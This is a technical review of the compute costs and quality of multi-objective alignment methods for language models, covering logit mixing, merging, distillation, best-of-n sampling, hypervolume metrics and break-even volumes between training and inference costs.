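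Drafting is less useful on a busy server, because checking drafts uses arithmetic capacity that other requests need. If the model checks six tokens at a time for each request, a B200 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 47 requests instead of 281. Geuter and colleagues cite measurements in which EAGLE-2, an established drafting method, lowered throughput by up to 50% at large batch sizes. Drafting can still help below the limit when conversations are long, because one read of a request's KV cache serves all the tokens being checked.

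### Training one policy to imitate the guided one

*Distillation* removes the entire overhead during use. Developers run the guided method once to produce training data, then train an ordinary policy to give the same responses. If users choose their own weights, the new policy also has to read the weights $w$, as a conditioned policy does. One suitable training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w,x,y}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_w(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},w)\big),$$

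where $\pi_w$ is the guided policy and $\pi_\theta$ the new one. Logit mixing and GenARM compute a probability for every possible next token, so the new policy can learn from all of them. Best-of-$n$ and blockwise decoding provide only the selected text.

Generating the data takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once. With 10,000 prompts, eleven weightings per prompt and 300 tokens per response, the guided method has to generate 33 million tokens. Nobody is waiting for these responses, so the developers can use large batches and slow methods.

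Son and colleagues provide the best evidence for distillation. They trained a policy on RMOD's responses, and it nearly matched RMOD's win rate while running at the speed of an ordinary policy. However, RMOD computes its own weights, so this experiment does not show whether a distilled policy would follow weights set by users.

Distillation also requires training, and the main reason to use reward guidance with a large model is to avoid training it. An operator who lacks the resources to train a 65-billion-parameter model would have to distil into a smaller one and accept its lower quality. Adding an objective requires generating new data and training again.

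Guidance can still improve a policy after training. When Shen and colleagues added reward-guided decoding to their multi-head model, its accuracy on maths problems rose from 0.725 to 0.800 and its helpfulness score on general questions rose from 0.639 to 0.717. They had trained the model on preference pairs, so a policy distilled from guided responses might retain more of this gain. But a search may be harder to imitate than a mixture of logits, because the policy has to predict which of several candidates the reward model would score highest.

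*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) gives another reason why guidance can help even a perfectly trained policy. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its base model, so the policy can still favour a response with a lower reward. For example, if the base model generates one response ten times as often as another whose reward is one point higher, then with $\beta=1$ the trained policy still generates the worse response 3.7 times as often as the better one. The paper's method therefore runs both the trained policy and the base model, which requires two forward passes per token. It picks the token whose probability training has increased by the largest factor, ignoring tokens that the trained policy rates as very unlikely.

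## Comparing quality at equal inference cost

Papers on multi-objective alignment usually compare the quality of responses without asking what each response cost to generate. On that basis, logit mixing tends to beat merging. An operator with a fixed budget has a reason to doubt this ranking:

1. Logit mixing gives better trade-offs between objectives than a merged policy.
2. Logit mixing needs more computation for each token.
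3. The operator could spend the same computation on the merged policy, for example by generating several responses and keeping the best.
4. Comparing one response from each method therefore doesn't show which gives better responses for the same budget.

The extra computation is well established for busy servers, although a single user can notice almost none of it when the branches are adapters. The quality advantage varies more than the usual plots suggest, and there is little direct evidence of what a merged policy could do with more computation at inference.

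### Hypervolume

A method tested with eleven weightings produces eleven points, each giving the average reward for every objective. *Hypervolume* turns these points into one number: the size of the region that lies above a fixed reference point and below at least one of the method's points. With two objectives, the region is an area. Leave out every point that another point beats on both objectives, and order the rest $(a_1,b_1),\dots,(a_m,b_m)$ from the highest first reward to the lowest. With the reference point $(z_1,z_2)$ and $b_0=z_2$, the hypervolume is

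$$\mathrm{HV}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(a_i-z_1)(b_i-b_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a method's points for helpfulness and harmlessness are (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), and the reference point is (0, 0). The hypervolume is $4\times1+3\times2+1\times1=11$. Adding a point at (2, 2) would not change the hypervolume, because (3, 3) is better on both objectives.

The choice of reference point can reverse a ranking by hypervolume. Suppose one method always scores (3, 3) on two objectives, while another reaches only (4, 1) and (1, 4). The first method has the larger hypervolume when the reference point is (0, 0), by 9 to 7, but the smaller one when it is (−2, −2), by 25 to 27, because a lower reference point favors extreme results. Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both define hypervolume in an appendix without giving the coordinates of their reference point.

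Hypervolume also does not depend on which weights produced which point. A method would get the same score if it gave helpful answers to users who asked for harmless ones, and vice versa. Many papers therefore add the *mean inner product*, the average of the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$ over all the weightings tested. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a response with rewards of (4, 1) has a weighted reward of 3.4, while one with rewards of (1, 4) has only 1.6.

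### Results on safety alignment

Three papers compare these methods on the same task, with Alpaca-7B as the base model and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Separate reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows the hypervolumes and the number of forward passes per token.

| Method | Passes per token | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
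| Merged policy | 1 | 69.79 | 68.54 | not tested |
| MOD | 2 | 89.96 | 88.73 | 114.05 |
| GenARM | 3 | 99.34 | 97.68 | 110.66 |
| PARM | 2 | 113.38 | 108.95 | 102.64 |
| UniARM | 2 | not tested | 129.16 | not tested |
| CAGE | 3, plus the equilibrium search | not tested | not tested | 261.26 |

Lin et al. and Xie et al. ranked the four methods they both tested in the same order, and both found MOD 29% above the merged policy. Their set-ups are almost identical, with 1,500 test prompts and eleven weightings each. The main difference in generation is the maximum response length, which is 1,024 tokens in one and 512 in the other. The agreement shows that the result is repeatable under these conditions, but gives little evidence about other conditions.

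Hypervolume multiplies the two rewards, so improving each by only about 14%, measured from the reference point, makes the area 29% larger. A merged policy with twice the computation would have to improve by about that much on each reward to catch up with MOD.

Chen and colleagues found MOD 11% above PARM, whereas Lin and colleagues had found PARM 26% above MOD. By mean inner product, MOD, GenARM and PARM were nearly tied in the newer test, at 0.502 to 0.513. That test differed from the earlier one in several ways. It used 1,000 prompts and greedy decoding, and the plotted weightings gave helpfulness between 0.1 and 0.8, leaving out the extremes. MOD's adapters had rank 64 instead of 8, and GenARM's had rank 4 instead of 8. Nobody has tested which of these changes reversed the order of MOD and PARM.

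The choice of weightings alone may change a method's score substantially. Chen and colleagues also tested CAGE+, a version of CAGE that uses PARM's shared reward model. It scored 176.60 with its default settings. When they varied the settings, they used weightings in steps of 0.2, and all six variants scored between 233 and 275, whether they considered more or fewer candidate tokens than the default. The weightings are a more likely explanation than the settings, since it would be odd for the default to score worse than the values on both sides of it. The increase of at least 32% is larger than MOD's lead over merging.

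This effect shows how much the scores depend on the test, but it doesn't invalidate the comparisons within a paper, because methods in the same column share the same weightings. The papers also give these scores without uncertainty ranges. A lead of 10% or 20% in a single table is therefore a weak reason to double the compute per token.

The choice is easier when the better method needs no more passes. In the first two columns, PARM beats GenARM with one pass fewer. UniARM beats PARM by 18.5% with the same number of passes, although only its developers have reported that comparison. GenARM's higher hypervolume is a weaker reason to use its three passes, because GenARM may not follow the weights well. Lin and colleagues measured a mean inner product of 0.80 for GenARM and 1.40 for the merged policy, but Xie and colleagues measured 1.78 for GenARM and 1.61 for merging. MOD beat merging on this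 measure in both papers.

CAGE has by far the highest hypervolume in its paper, and its lead is too large for the settings alone to explain. However, Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that CAGE takes 67.0 seconds per prompt on an A100, compared with 22.3 for GenARM, whose reward models it reuses. The search for the equilibrium therefore takes about 45 seconds, two thirds of the total. GenARM could generate three responses in sequence, or more in a batch, in the time CAGE takes to generate one. On a second task with three objectives, CAGE's hypervolume was only 7.26, against 7.17 for GenARM, and GenARM did better when the weights ignored helpfulness. CAGE's extra time may therefore not be worthwhile on other tasks, despite its large gain on the first.

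### How much mixing gains over merging

Shi and colleagues report that MOD improves on merging by 12.8% with three equally weighted objectives, with an average weighted reward of 0.44 compared with 0.39. This percentage depends on the reward scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding one point to every reward would leave the difference unchanged but reduce the percentage to 3.6%. If the weighted reward behaved like a Bradley–Terry score, a lead of 0.05 would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 51% of the time.

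The advantage also depends on how the user weights the objectives. Shi and colleagues tested ten weightings that give all three objectives some weight. MOD had a higher reward than merging for seven of them, and its lead was largest, at 0.17, when humour had a weight of 0.6. Merging did better for the other three, all of which gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4. For a user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness and humour 0.1 each, MOD would achieve a reward of 1.19 with three passes per token, while the merged policy would achieve 1.27 with one. Averaged over the ten weightings, the reward was 0.79 for MOD and 0.73 for merging.

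There is a theoretical reason to expect some advantage. Shi and colleagues prove that the best policy for a given weighting may not be among the possible merges. Their counterexample has only three responses, which the base model generates equally often, and each objective gives one point to a different response. The network computes each response's logit by multiplying a parameter in one layer by a parameter in the next. In each specialised model, both parameters are 1 for the response its objective rewards and 0 for the others.

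If the merging weights are $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$, both parameters for response $i$ become $\lambda_i$ after merging, so its logit is $\lambda_i^2$. For a user with weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 and $\beta=1$, the best logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, up to a constant. Logit mixing produces exactly these. Merging with the user's weights gives 0, 1/9 and 4/9, so the most valuable response has a probability of 42% instead of 45%. No other merging weights can reach the optimum, because they would have to equal the square roots of the best logits. Those square roots add up to at least 1.39, whichever constant is added to the logits, while merging weights add up to 1.

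The loss is small in this example, and the theorem does not predict its size in a real network. Shi and colleagues also point out that the best merging weights may differ from the user's preference weights in complicated ways. The one-off search for merging weights described earlier could recover part of the loss. With two objectives, the search would probably not raise the hypervolume much, since eleven merges already cover the whole range between the two specialised models.

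### Several responses from the merged policy

On a busy server, mixing three models takes about as long as generating three or four responses with a merged policy. In the earlier example of a B200 with 32 conversations of 1,000 tokens, each step takes 11.5 milliseconds when three full models of 7 billion parameters run in turn, and about 10.1 milliseconds when the merged policy generates four responses to each conversation.

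Choosing the best response takes extra time because reward models must score every candidate. If each prompt has 700 tokens and each response 300, mixing takes about 3.5 seconds for the whole batch. Scoring four candidates per prompt with three 7-billion-parameter reward models takes about 1.1 seconds, which would push the total past 3.5 seconds, so only three candidates fit. Four fit with much smaller reward models, such as the ones based on GPT-2 Large that Shi and colleagues used for helpfulness and harmlessness.

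When the server handles one conversation at a time, mixing three full models takes 5.4 milliseconds per token. In that time, the merged policy could generate one token for each of more than 50 responses. If the specialised models are adapters that run as branches of one batch, the time budget for mixing covers about three responses at any load, because an extra branch adds about as much time per token as an extra response.

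Choosing the best of three responses from the merged policy may be enough to outscore MOD. If the rewards of different responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The merged policy's rewards would then need a standard deviation of about 0.07 to make up MOD's average lead of about 0.06, and 0.2 to make up its largest lead, 0.17. The rewards of real responses probably vary more than this, since average helpfulness scores ranged from −0.83 to 1.91 across policies. However, part of the gain would be illusory if the same reward model were used both to choose the response and to score it.

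Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem mathematically. They compare best-of-$n$ with a better policy and bound the difference in true reward. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and provided that $n$ is large enough, the bound is

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $\varepsilon$ is the typical error of the reward model on the sampled policy's responses. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how rarely the sampled policy generates what the better policy would. If the better policy generates only responses from the best tenth of the sampled policy's output, $C$ is 10. Sampling more candidates reduces the first term, because a good response is more likely to be among them, but increases the second, because the reward model is more likely to badly overrate one of them.

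With $R_{\max}=1$, $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the expression is lowest at 100 candidates, where it equals 0.30, and rises to 0.64 at 1,000. These numbers are only illustrative because the expression omits constants, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow with $\sqrt{n}$. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $n$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They propose a different selection rule that limits how much a high score can raise a response's chance of being chosen. With this rule, accuracy stayed nearly level as $n$ grew.

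Three or four candidates are probably too few for this decline to matter, although a single user's budget of 50 could be enough to cause it if the reward model is poor. Coverage is the more serious limit for small budgets. If only 1% of the merged policy's responses are good compromises, three candidates have a 3% chance of including one, and an even chance requires 69. Logit mixing can make such a compromise much more likely at each step, so it may keep its advantage on prompts where the objectives conflict most.

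### A larger model or a better prompt

The operator could also use the budget for a larger merged model. For the same 32 conversations, a merged policy with the dimensions of LLaMA 2 13B takes at least 6.5 milliseconds per step. Mixing two full 7-billion-parameter models takes 7.7 milliseconds if they run in turn, or 5.9 if they run as adapter branches. The larger policy is faster than mixing full models and slightly slower than mixing adapters. None of these papers compares the quality of the two options.

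The closest evidence comes from *MATO*, which tests decoding methods on models of several sizes. The test has 945 queries, each with four preferences, and GPT-4o scores the responses from 1 to 5 on how well they meet those preferences. The preference prompt lists all four preferences in one prompt, while the methods below it in the table require additional computation at every token.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
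|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences given | 2.78 | 3.36 | 3.66 |
| Preference prompt | 3.07 | 3.97 | 4.19 |
| Linear Alignment | 2.78 | 3.87 | 4.19 |
| Amulet | 2.06 | 2.92 | 3.79 |
| OPAD | 2.99 | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| *MATO* | 3.23 | 4.08 | 4.30 |

With four preferences, *MATO*'s method runs the model six times per token. On the smaller Llama model, which has about 1.2 billion parameters, this takes nearly as much arithmetic as one pass of the 8-billion-parameter model. With this method, the small model scores 3.23, while the large one scores 3.97 with a simple prompt and 3.36 when the prompt omits the preferences. A single user might get a faster response from the small model if its six passes run in parallel, but on a server limited by arithmetic, the larger model is clearly the better use of compute.

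Model size mattered much less for safety alignment. When Xie and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide two base models, the hypervolume was 129.16 with Alpaca-7B and 131.81 with Alpaca-65B. This 2% increase required reading five times as many parameters per token. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, PARM with the small base model scored 113.38, almost as much as GenARM with the large one (114.76). One possible reason is that these rewards measure how helpful and cautious a response is, which depends less on knowledge than following four detailed preferences does.

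Prompting takes the least computation of the alternatives, yet on Qwen3-8B its average score of 4.19 equals that of Linear Alignment, which starts from the same prompt and then adjusts the token probabilities at every step. Linear Alignment did slightly better on two other measures. It met all four preferences in 72% of responses, compared with 70% for prompting, and its average score for the worst-served preference was 3.31 versus 3.23. Amulet takes 0.15 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 for prompting, and scores lower on all the models in the table. It was designed for a single preference, which may explain why.

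The prompt alone accounts for 0.53 of the 0.64 points that *MATO*'s method gains over the model without preferences. To gain the other 0.11 points, the method takes two to four times as long per token as prompting alone, depending on whether the branches run in parallel. The operator could use that time to generate two to four responses with the prompt and keep the best, but *MATO* does not test this.

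In this test, all four preferences have equal weight, which suits prompting. When *MATO* varied the weights of helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2, the prompt's results were unevenly spread, so users could not reliably control the balance by changing the numbers. MOD and Rewards-in-Context produced smooth trade-offs, although their overall rewards were generally lower. For users who want to adjust the balance, a conditioned policy such as Rewards-in-Context, which needs one pass per token, is therefore a stronger competitor to logit mixing than a plain prompt is.

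### Designing a fair test

None of the five papers reporting these quality results compares methods at equal computation or latency. Rashid et al. and Son et al. do list generation times beside their rewards. Readers can use these times to identify methods that are both slower and worse, but not to rank a slow method with high rewards against a fast one with lower rewards.

A fair test would find the best result that each method can achieve within a given budget. If $S_m$ contains all the settings of method $m$, such as the size of the model and the number of candidates, the quantity to plot is

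$$Q_m(c)=\max\{\,q(s):\; s\in S_m,\ \mathrm{cost}(s)\le c\,\},$$

where $q(s)$ is the quality with setting $s$ and $c$ is the budget. Each method then has a curve instead of a single point. The curves may cross, in which case the better method depends on the budget.

All methods should run on the same GPUs and serving software, with the same optimisations available to each. The software should batch candidates and adapter branches, share cached prompts, and use speculative decoding where it helps. Otherwise the test may measure how well each method was programmed, as happened when separate scorer calls made ARGS look six times slower than FaRMA.

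The test should measure the latency of a single request and, for a busy server, the GPU time per response at the largest batch that meets a latency limit. Both figures should include the time spent reading the prompt, scoring candidates and generating text that the method later discards. Testing at several batch sizes in between would show where the ranking of methods changes.

The test should use the same prompts, response length limit and preference weights for every method, including extreme weights. Longer responses take more compute and may also earn higher rewards, so the test should report the inference cost per response and the average length, then repeat the comparison with responses of similar length. If the service lets users choose the weights, each batch should mix requests with different weights, because merged policies with different weights cannot share a batch.

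The quality comparison should include the hypervolume, its reference point, and the weighted reward for each weighting. The final evaluation should use human raters or a reward model that was not used in training or selection. Repeating the training with different random seeds and resampling the prompts would show which differences are larger than expected by chance.

A small version of this test would need little new work, because the Alpaca-7B comparison already includes specialised models, prompts and eleven weightings. Generating two responses per prompt with the merged policy takes about as much decoding time as running MOD's two adapters as branches, though choosing between the responses takes additional time. If choosing the better response raised the merged policy's hypervolume by more than 29%, MOD would lose its lead on the task where the published evidence for it is most consistent.

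## When running costs outweigh savings in training

Training happens once, but a decoding-time method adds computation for every token generated. With enough use, a method that needs less training can therefore require more computation overall. The number of tokens at which this happens is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on what a paper's reported training hours include.

### The break-even volume

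If method $m$ takes $T_m$ GPU-seconds to train and $c_m$ GPU-seconds to generate each token, its total cost after $V$ tokens is

$$C_m(V)=T_m+V\,c_m.$$

Suppose method A takes longer to train than method B but less time per token. Their total costs are equal at the *break-even volume*

$$V^{*}=\frac{T_A-T_B}{c_B-c_A}.$$

B takes less total compute time than A only below this volume, and never does if it takes at least as long to train. The time per token should include prompt processing, scoring and discarded text. The formula assumes that both methods give equally good responses, but the previous section showed that few papers compare response quality at equal compute.

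Multiplying $V^*$ by $c_B$ gives the hours of generation after which B has used up its saving:

$$H^{*}=\frac{T_A-T_B}{1-c_A/c_B}.$$

The break-even point, measured in GPU-hours of generation, depends only on the training saving and the ratio of the two methods' generation times per token. If method B saves 100 GPU-hours in training but takes twice as long per token as method A, half of its generation time is overhead, so the saving is used up after 200 GPU-hours of generation.

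### Training hours and latency in one comparison

*MATO* reports training hours and time per token for several methods, using Qwen3-8B on A100 GPUs. The trained methods balance two objectives, helpfulness and humour. The last three columns of the table show the sum of training and generation time, with an hour of either counted equally.

| Method | Training | Seconds per token | Total after 100,000 tokens | After 1 million | After 10 million |
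|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 143.77 h | 0.05 | 145 h | 158 h | 283 h |
| MOD | 131.43 h | 0.12 | 135 h | 165 h | 465 h |
| Rewards-in-Context | 3.4 h | 0.05 | 4.8 h | 17 h | 142 h |
| *MATO*, sequential | 0 | 0.16 | 4.4 h | 44 h | 444 h |
| Preference prompt | 0 | 0.06 | 1.7 h | 17 h | 167 h |

MOD takes 12.34 hours less to train than MORLHF, but 0.07 seconds longer to generate each token. The extra generation time cancels the training saving after about 635,000 tokens, or 2,100 responses of 300 tokens. Generating that much text one token at a time takes MOD 21 hours. Because the times per token are rounded to two decimal places, the break-even volume could be anywhere from 555,000 to 740,000 tokens.

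Rewards-in-Context needs less compute than MOD for both training and generation, so it uses less in total however much text is generated. It also generates text as fast as MORLHF and takes about a fortieth of the training time.

The method in *MATO* needs no training, but its total time, including training, is lower than that of Rewards-in-Context only for the first 111,000 tokens, or about 370 responses. It is lower than MORLHF's for 4.7 million tokens and MOD's for 11.8 million. Running the method's branches in parallel reduces its time to 0.12 seconds per token. Its total time is then lower than that of Rewards-in-Context for 175,000 tokens, and lower than MOD's however many tokens are generated.

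A prompt that lists the preferences takes less compute than *MATO*'s method at any query volume, so only better responses can justify using the method. With two objectives, its average preference score is barely higher than the prompt's, at 4.33 against 4.31. The gap is wider with six objectives (3.88 against 3.51) and with ten (3.15 against 2.97). *MATO* suggests that prompting may be preferable for two to four objectives when latency matters most.

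### What the hours cover

*MATO* tests six weightings. It does not state whether the 143.77 hours for MORLHF cover one of these weightings or all six, or whether the 131.43 hours for MOD cover one specialised model or both. There are three plausible readings:

| Reading | MORLHF, six weightings | MOD, two models | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures are totals | 144 h | 131 h | 635,000 tokens |
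| MORLHF's figure is for one weighting, MOD's for both models | 863 h | 131 h | 37.6 million tokens |
| Each figure is for one model | 863 h | 263 h | 30.8 million tokens |

If both figures are totals, each MORLHF model took 24 hours and each of MOD's models took 66. That would be strange, because MORLHF's two extreme weightings put all the weight on one objective, which makes them the same single-objective problems that MOD's models are trained on. The third reading is the most natural, with 144 hours for a model trained on both rewards and 131 for a model trained on one. Running a second small reward model could account for the difference.

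On the third reading, MOD's saving lasts about 50 times as long as it does under the printed totals, if the operator needs all six weightings. If the operator needs only one, MOD uses more compute from the start, because it requires two training runs and MORLHF requires one. Rewards-in-Context uses less compute than MOD on every reading, because its single model covers all the weightings.

The break-even volume also depends on the number of GPUs, which *MATO* does not report. If training used eight GPUs and generation used one, saving 12.34 hours of wall-clock time in training would save 99 GPU-hours, and the break-even volume would rise from 635,000 to 5.1 million tokens.

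A well-run server would change the break-even volume even more. On a full H100 with requests of 4,096 tokens, a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B can generate at most about 4,900 tokens per second as a merged policy and 2,450 as two adapter branches. The branches therefore need an extra 0.0002 GPU-seconds per token instead of 0.07, which uses up a saving of 12.34 GPU-hours after about 220 million tokens. The server generates those tokens in 25 hours, close to the 21 hours in *MATO*'s set-up, so break-even times in GPU-hours carry over from research code to production much better than token counts do.

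### One training run for each weighting

With $P$ weightings, MORLHF needs $P$ training runs, while logit mixing needs one for each of the $k$ objectives. If every run takes $t$ GPU-seconds, the break-even volume is

$$V^{*}=\frac{(P-k)\,t}{c_{\text{mix}}-c_{\text{single}}},$$

where $c_{\text{mix}}$ and $c_{\text{single}}$ are the costs per token of mixing and of a single policy. Mixing saves nothing in training unless there are more weightings than objectives. Shi and colleagues expect there to be many more. They note that applications usually have fewer than five objectives, whereas the number of different user preferences has no limit.

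The training costs that Lee and colleagues report for MAESTRO's competitors fit the formula closely, at 9.3 GPU-hours for each of the eleven separately trained models and 9.25 for each of the two Rewarded Soups models. Other papers give quite different figures. *UC-MOA* (2025), which trains a conditioned policy on LLaMA 2 7B, compares methods for ten weightings of two rewards on A100 GPUs. *MOSLIM* (2025), which also puts preferences in the prompt, lists GPU-hours for 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models.

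| Source | MORLHF | Models for merging or mixing | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 102 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| *UC-MOA*, assistant task | 726.5 | 69.5 | 20.3 |
| *UC-MOA*, summaries | 216.9 | 15.9 | 5.7 |
| *MOSLIM* | 196 | 400 | 300 |
| *MATO*, hours as printed | 143.77 | 131.43 | 3.4 |

In *MOSLIM*, MORLHF takes about half as long to train as the models for Rewarded Soups, probably because the MORLHF figure covers a single weighting ($P=1$ and $k=2$). With those values, logit mixing would take more compute than MORLHF both to train and to run. *UC-MOA* counts ten weightings, and MORLHF takes longer to train than Rewarded Soups in that comparison. Readers who compare training times without checking $P$ could draw opposite conclusions from the two papers.

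MOD could use the same specialised models as Rewarded Soups, so on *UC-MOA*'s assistant task it would save 657 GPU-hours compared with MORLHF. If mixing doubles the time per token, the extra time would cancel that saving after 1,314 GPU-hours of generation. One GPU running constantly would reach that point in 55 days, and eight would reach it in a week.

The same calculation works for each weighting separately. A MORLHF model on this task took about 73 GPU-hours to train. Once the specialised models exist, training another model for one weighting saves compute if mixing would otherwise use more than about 146 GPU-hours to generate text for it. An operator could therefore train policies for the few most popular weightings and use mixing for the rest.

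Operators can also choose how many weightings to support and give each user the nearest one. This avoids training a model for every balance of two rewards, which Rame and colleagues point out would take infinitely many models with MORLHF. If the best achievable rewards change smoothly with the weights, the loss from using the nearest weighting grows roughly with the square of its distance from the user's preferred one. Halving the spacing between supported weightings then doubles the number of training runs but cuts the loss to about a quarter, so beyond some point further models are not worth training.

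Rewards-in-Context avoids this choice. Yang and colleagues score an existing dataset with every reward model, fine-tune the policy on the scored responses, and then fine-tune it again on new responses with good trade-offs. They report using about 10% of MORLHF's GPU-hours. Based on the table, the share could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, excluding the figure from *MOSLIM*, which probably counts only one weighting.

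These differences hardly affect the comparison with logit mixing. In Lee and colleagues' figures, the closest comparison for mixing, Rewards-in-Context takes 1.6 GPU-hours longer to train than the two specialised models. If mixing takes twice as long per token as a single model, it loses this advantage after 3.2 GPU-hours of generation. *UC-MOA*'s policy took only 8.9 to 11.3 GPU-hours to train on the assistant task and also runs as a single model, since one special token in the prompt selects the balance of objectives.

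### Merging and mixing the same models

Merging and logit mixing can start from the same specialised models. Lin and colleagues, for example, trained one DPO model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and used the pair for both merging (Rewarded Soups) and logit mixing (MOD). Training costs the same for both methods, so MOD is more expensive overall from the first token.

Mixing therefore has no advantage over merging just because it needs less training than MORLHF. It is worth choosing if its better responses, reflected in the 29% higher hypervolume in that experiment, justify a second forward pass per token. The exceptions are cases where the models cannot be merged or where, as an earlier section showed, a server without adapters would need a separate merged copy for every user.

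An operator who already has the specialised models can try both merging them into one model and mixing their outputs during decoding, since neither requires further training. If the merged model is good enough on the weightings that users choose most, the operator can use mixing only for requests where it makes a clear difference.

### When a reward model takes longer to train than a policy

Rashid and colleagues argue that training a reward model for guidance takes fewer resources than training a policy of the same size, because DPO also has to run a reference model and PPO has to run two additional models. Their training times show how much the comparison depends on the setup. The table combines these times with the generation times from the section on reward guidance. Its last column gives the number of responses after which DPO has taken less total wall-clock time.

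| Task | Method | Training | GPU-minutes | Responses until DPO is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | ARGS | 90 min on four A40s | 360 | 200 |
| | FaRMA | 70 min on four A40s | 280 | 2,700 |
| | DPO | 150 min on one A40 | 150 | |
| Dialogue | ARGS | 129 min on four A40s | 516 | 48 |
| | FaRMA | 110 min on four A40s | 440 | 700 |
| | DPO | 152 min on one A40 | 152 | |
| UltraFeedback | ARGS | 128 min on four A100s | 512 | 110 |
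| | FaRMA | 89 min on four A100s | 356 | 1,100 |
| | DPO | 223 min on one A100 | 223 | |

On the summaries, ARGS finishes training an hour before DPO but takes 0.3 minutes longer per response, so its total time exceeds DPO's after 200 responses. FaRMA's total stays below DPO's for about 2,700 responses, although the generation times are rounded and the true number could be as low as 2,000. Scoring ARGS's candidates in one batch might cut its generation time to six minutes per 100 summaries, which would keep its total below DPO's for 1,500 responses.

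Measured in GPU-minutes, neither method is ever ahead. The ARGS reward model for summaries used 360 GPU-minutes and the DPO policy used 150. The reward models finished training sooner only because they used four times as many GPUs. A developer with a deadline and four idle GPUs may care about elapsed time, but one who rents GPUs by the hour pays for GPU-minutes.

The general argument about reward models may still hold. Rashid and colleagues trained the DPO policies with LoRA but list no adapters in their settings for the reward models. Full fine-tuning and communication between the four GPUs probably explain much of the difference in training time. A reward model trained as an adapter on one GPU might well take less time than DPO.

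PARGS, a variant of ARGS that is also trained on partial responses, comes closer to the expected result. Training its reward model for summaries took 36 minutes on two A100s, or 72 GPU-minutes, while PPO took 106 minutes on one. But PARGS then needs about 0.29 minutes more per response, so fewer than 120 summaries use up the 34 GPU-minutes saved in training.

These experiments all have a single objective, so they leave out the main saving that reward guidance offers when users want different weightings. If the times for summaries also applied to two objectives and eleven weightings, eleven DPO policies would take 1,650 GPU-minutes to train and two FaRMA reward models would take 560. If three model calls per token also take 1.5 times as long as two, FaRMA's total GPU time would stay lower until about 20,000 responses had been generated. However, a merged policy would need only two DPO models,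 which would take 300 GPU-minutes to train. It would also generate text as fast as a single policy, so its total GPU time would be lower than FaRMA's from the first response.

### Conditions that favour each family

Which family of methods is cheapest depends mainly on traffic, how often the objectives change, and whether the operator can train the base model.

| Family | Favourable conditions |
|---|---|
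| Separate model per weighting | A few fixed weightings, each with heavy traffic |
| Merged policy | Fixed weightings and specialised models with a common starting point; individual weightings too, if the models are adapters |
| Conditioned policy | Many users with their own weightings, and objectives that rarely change |
| Logit mixing | Existing models that cannot be merged, or a gain in quality that justifies the extra passes |
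| Reward-guided decoding | A large base model that the operator cannot train, and a much smaller reward model |
| Prompting and other training-free methods | Few responses, or objectives that change often |

When traffic is low, running costs take longer to outweigh the savings in training. An internal tool that writes 50 responses of 300 tokens a day generates 15,000 tokens daily. At that volume and with the costs in *MATO*'s table, *MATO*'s training-free method would stay cheaper than Rewards-in-Context for a week and cheaper than MORLHF for ten months. Labour can extend these periods considerably. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prices an A100 that the provider can reclaim at short notice at $1.20 per hour, so a day of an engineer's time at $500 costs as much as 417 GPU-hours. If Rewards-in-Context takes one more day of an engineer's time to train than *MATO*'s method takes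 to set up, its lower running costs would take about two and a half years to recover the cost of that day alone.

If someone has already published suitable specialised models, an operator can mix them without training any. Based on the times in *MATO*, MOD would then take less total time for training and decoding than Rewards-in-Context for the first 175,000 tokens. Merging the published models into one policy would take even less time, if they are compatible.

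**Changing objectives.** New preference weights cost a conditioned policy nothing, but a new objective usually means training again. If the objectives change after every $D$ tokens, the cost per token becomes

$$c+\frac{T}{D}.$$

With 3.4 hours of training each time, Rewards-in-Context would take more compute than *MATO*'s method only if $D$, the number of tokens generated between changes of objectives, were below 111,000. To reach that point, a service that generates a million tokens a day would have to change its objectives nine times a day. With the printed figure for MORLHF, it would have to change them only every four days. Methods such as Swiss-Knife, which can switch objectives in 0.05 milliseconds, are therefore most useful when the objectives differ from one request to the next.

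*MATO*'s test with four preferences per query is close to that situation, because it draws on 107 preferences, from formal language to the use of metaphors. *MATO* leaves out the trained methods here because training for each objective would be impractical. A prompt can express all of these preferences without training, so prompting remains the alternative that needs the least compute.

A base model may be too large to train. When Lin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model steering a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, they left out Rewarded Soups and MOD because each would have required training two copies of the large model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that reinforcement learning for a 70-billion-parameter model takes 10,000 steps of 45 seconds on 64 A100s, which comes to 8,000 GPU-hours, or $9,600. Training two models would take 16,000 GPU-hours.

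Judging by the parameter counts, the smaller reward model accounts for about 10% of the generation time. Leaving aside the reward model's own training, running it would cancel out a training saving of 16,000 GPU-hours after 165,000 GPU-hours of generation. A server with eight GPUs would take more than two years to reach that point.

DPO would make the advantage much smaller. Rashid and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter DPO policy took 3.7 GPU-hours to train. If training time grows in proportion to parameter count, two 65-billion-parameter models would take about 69 GPU-hours, and the eight-GPU server would use up that saving in four days. An operator with enough memory to train adapters on the large model should therefore consider doing so.

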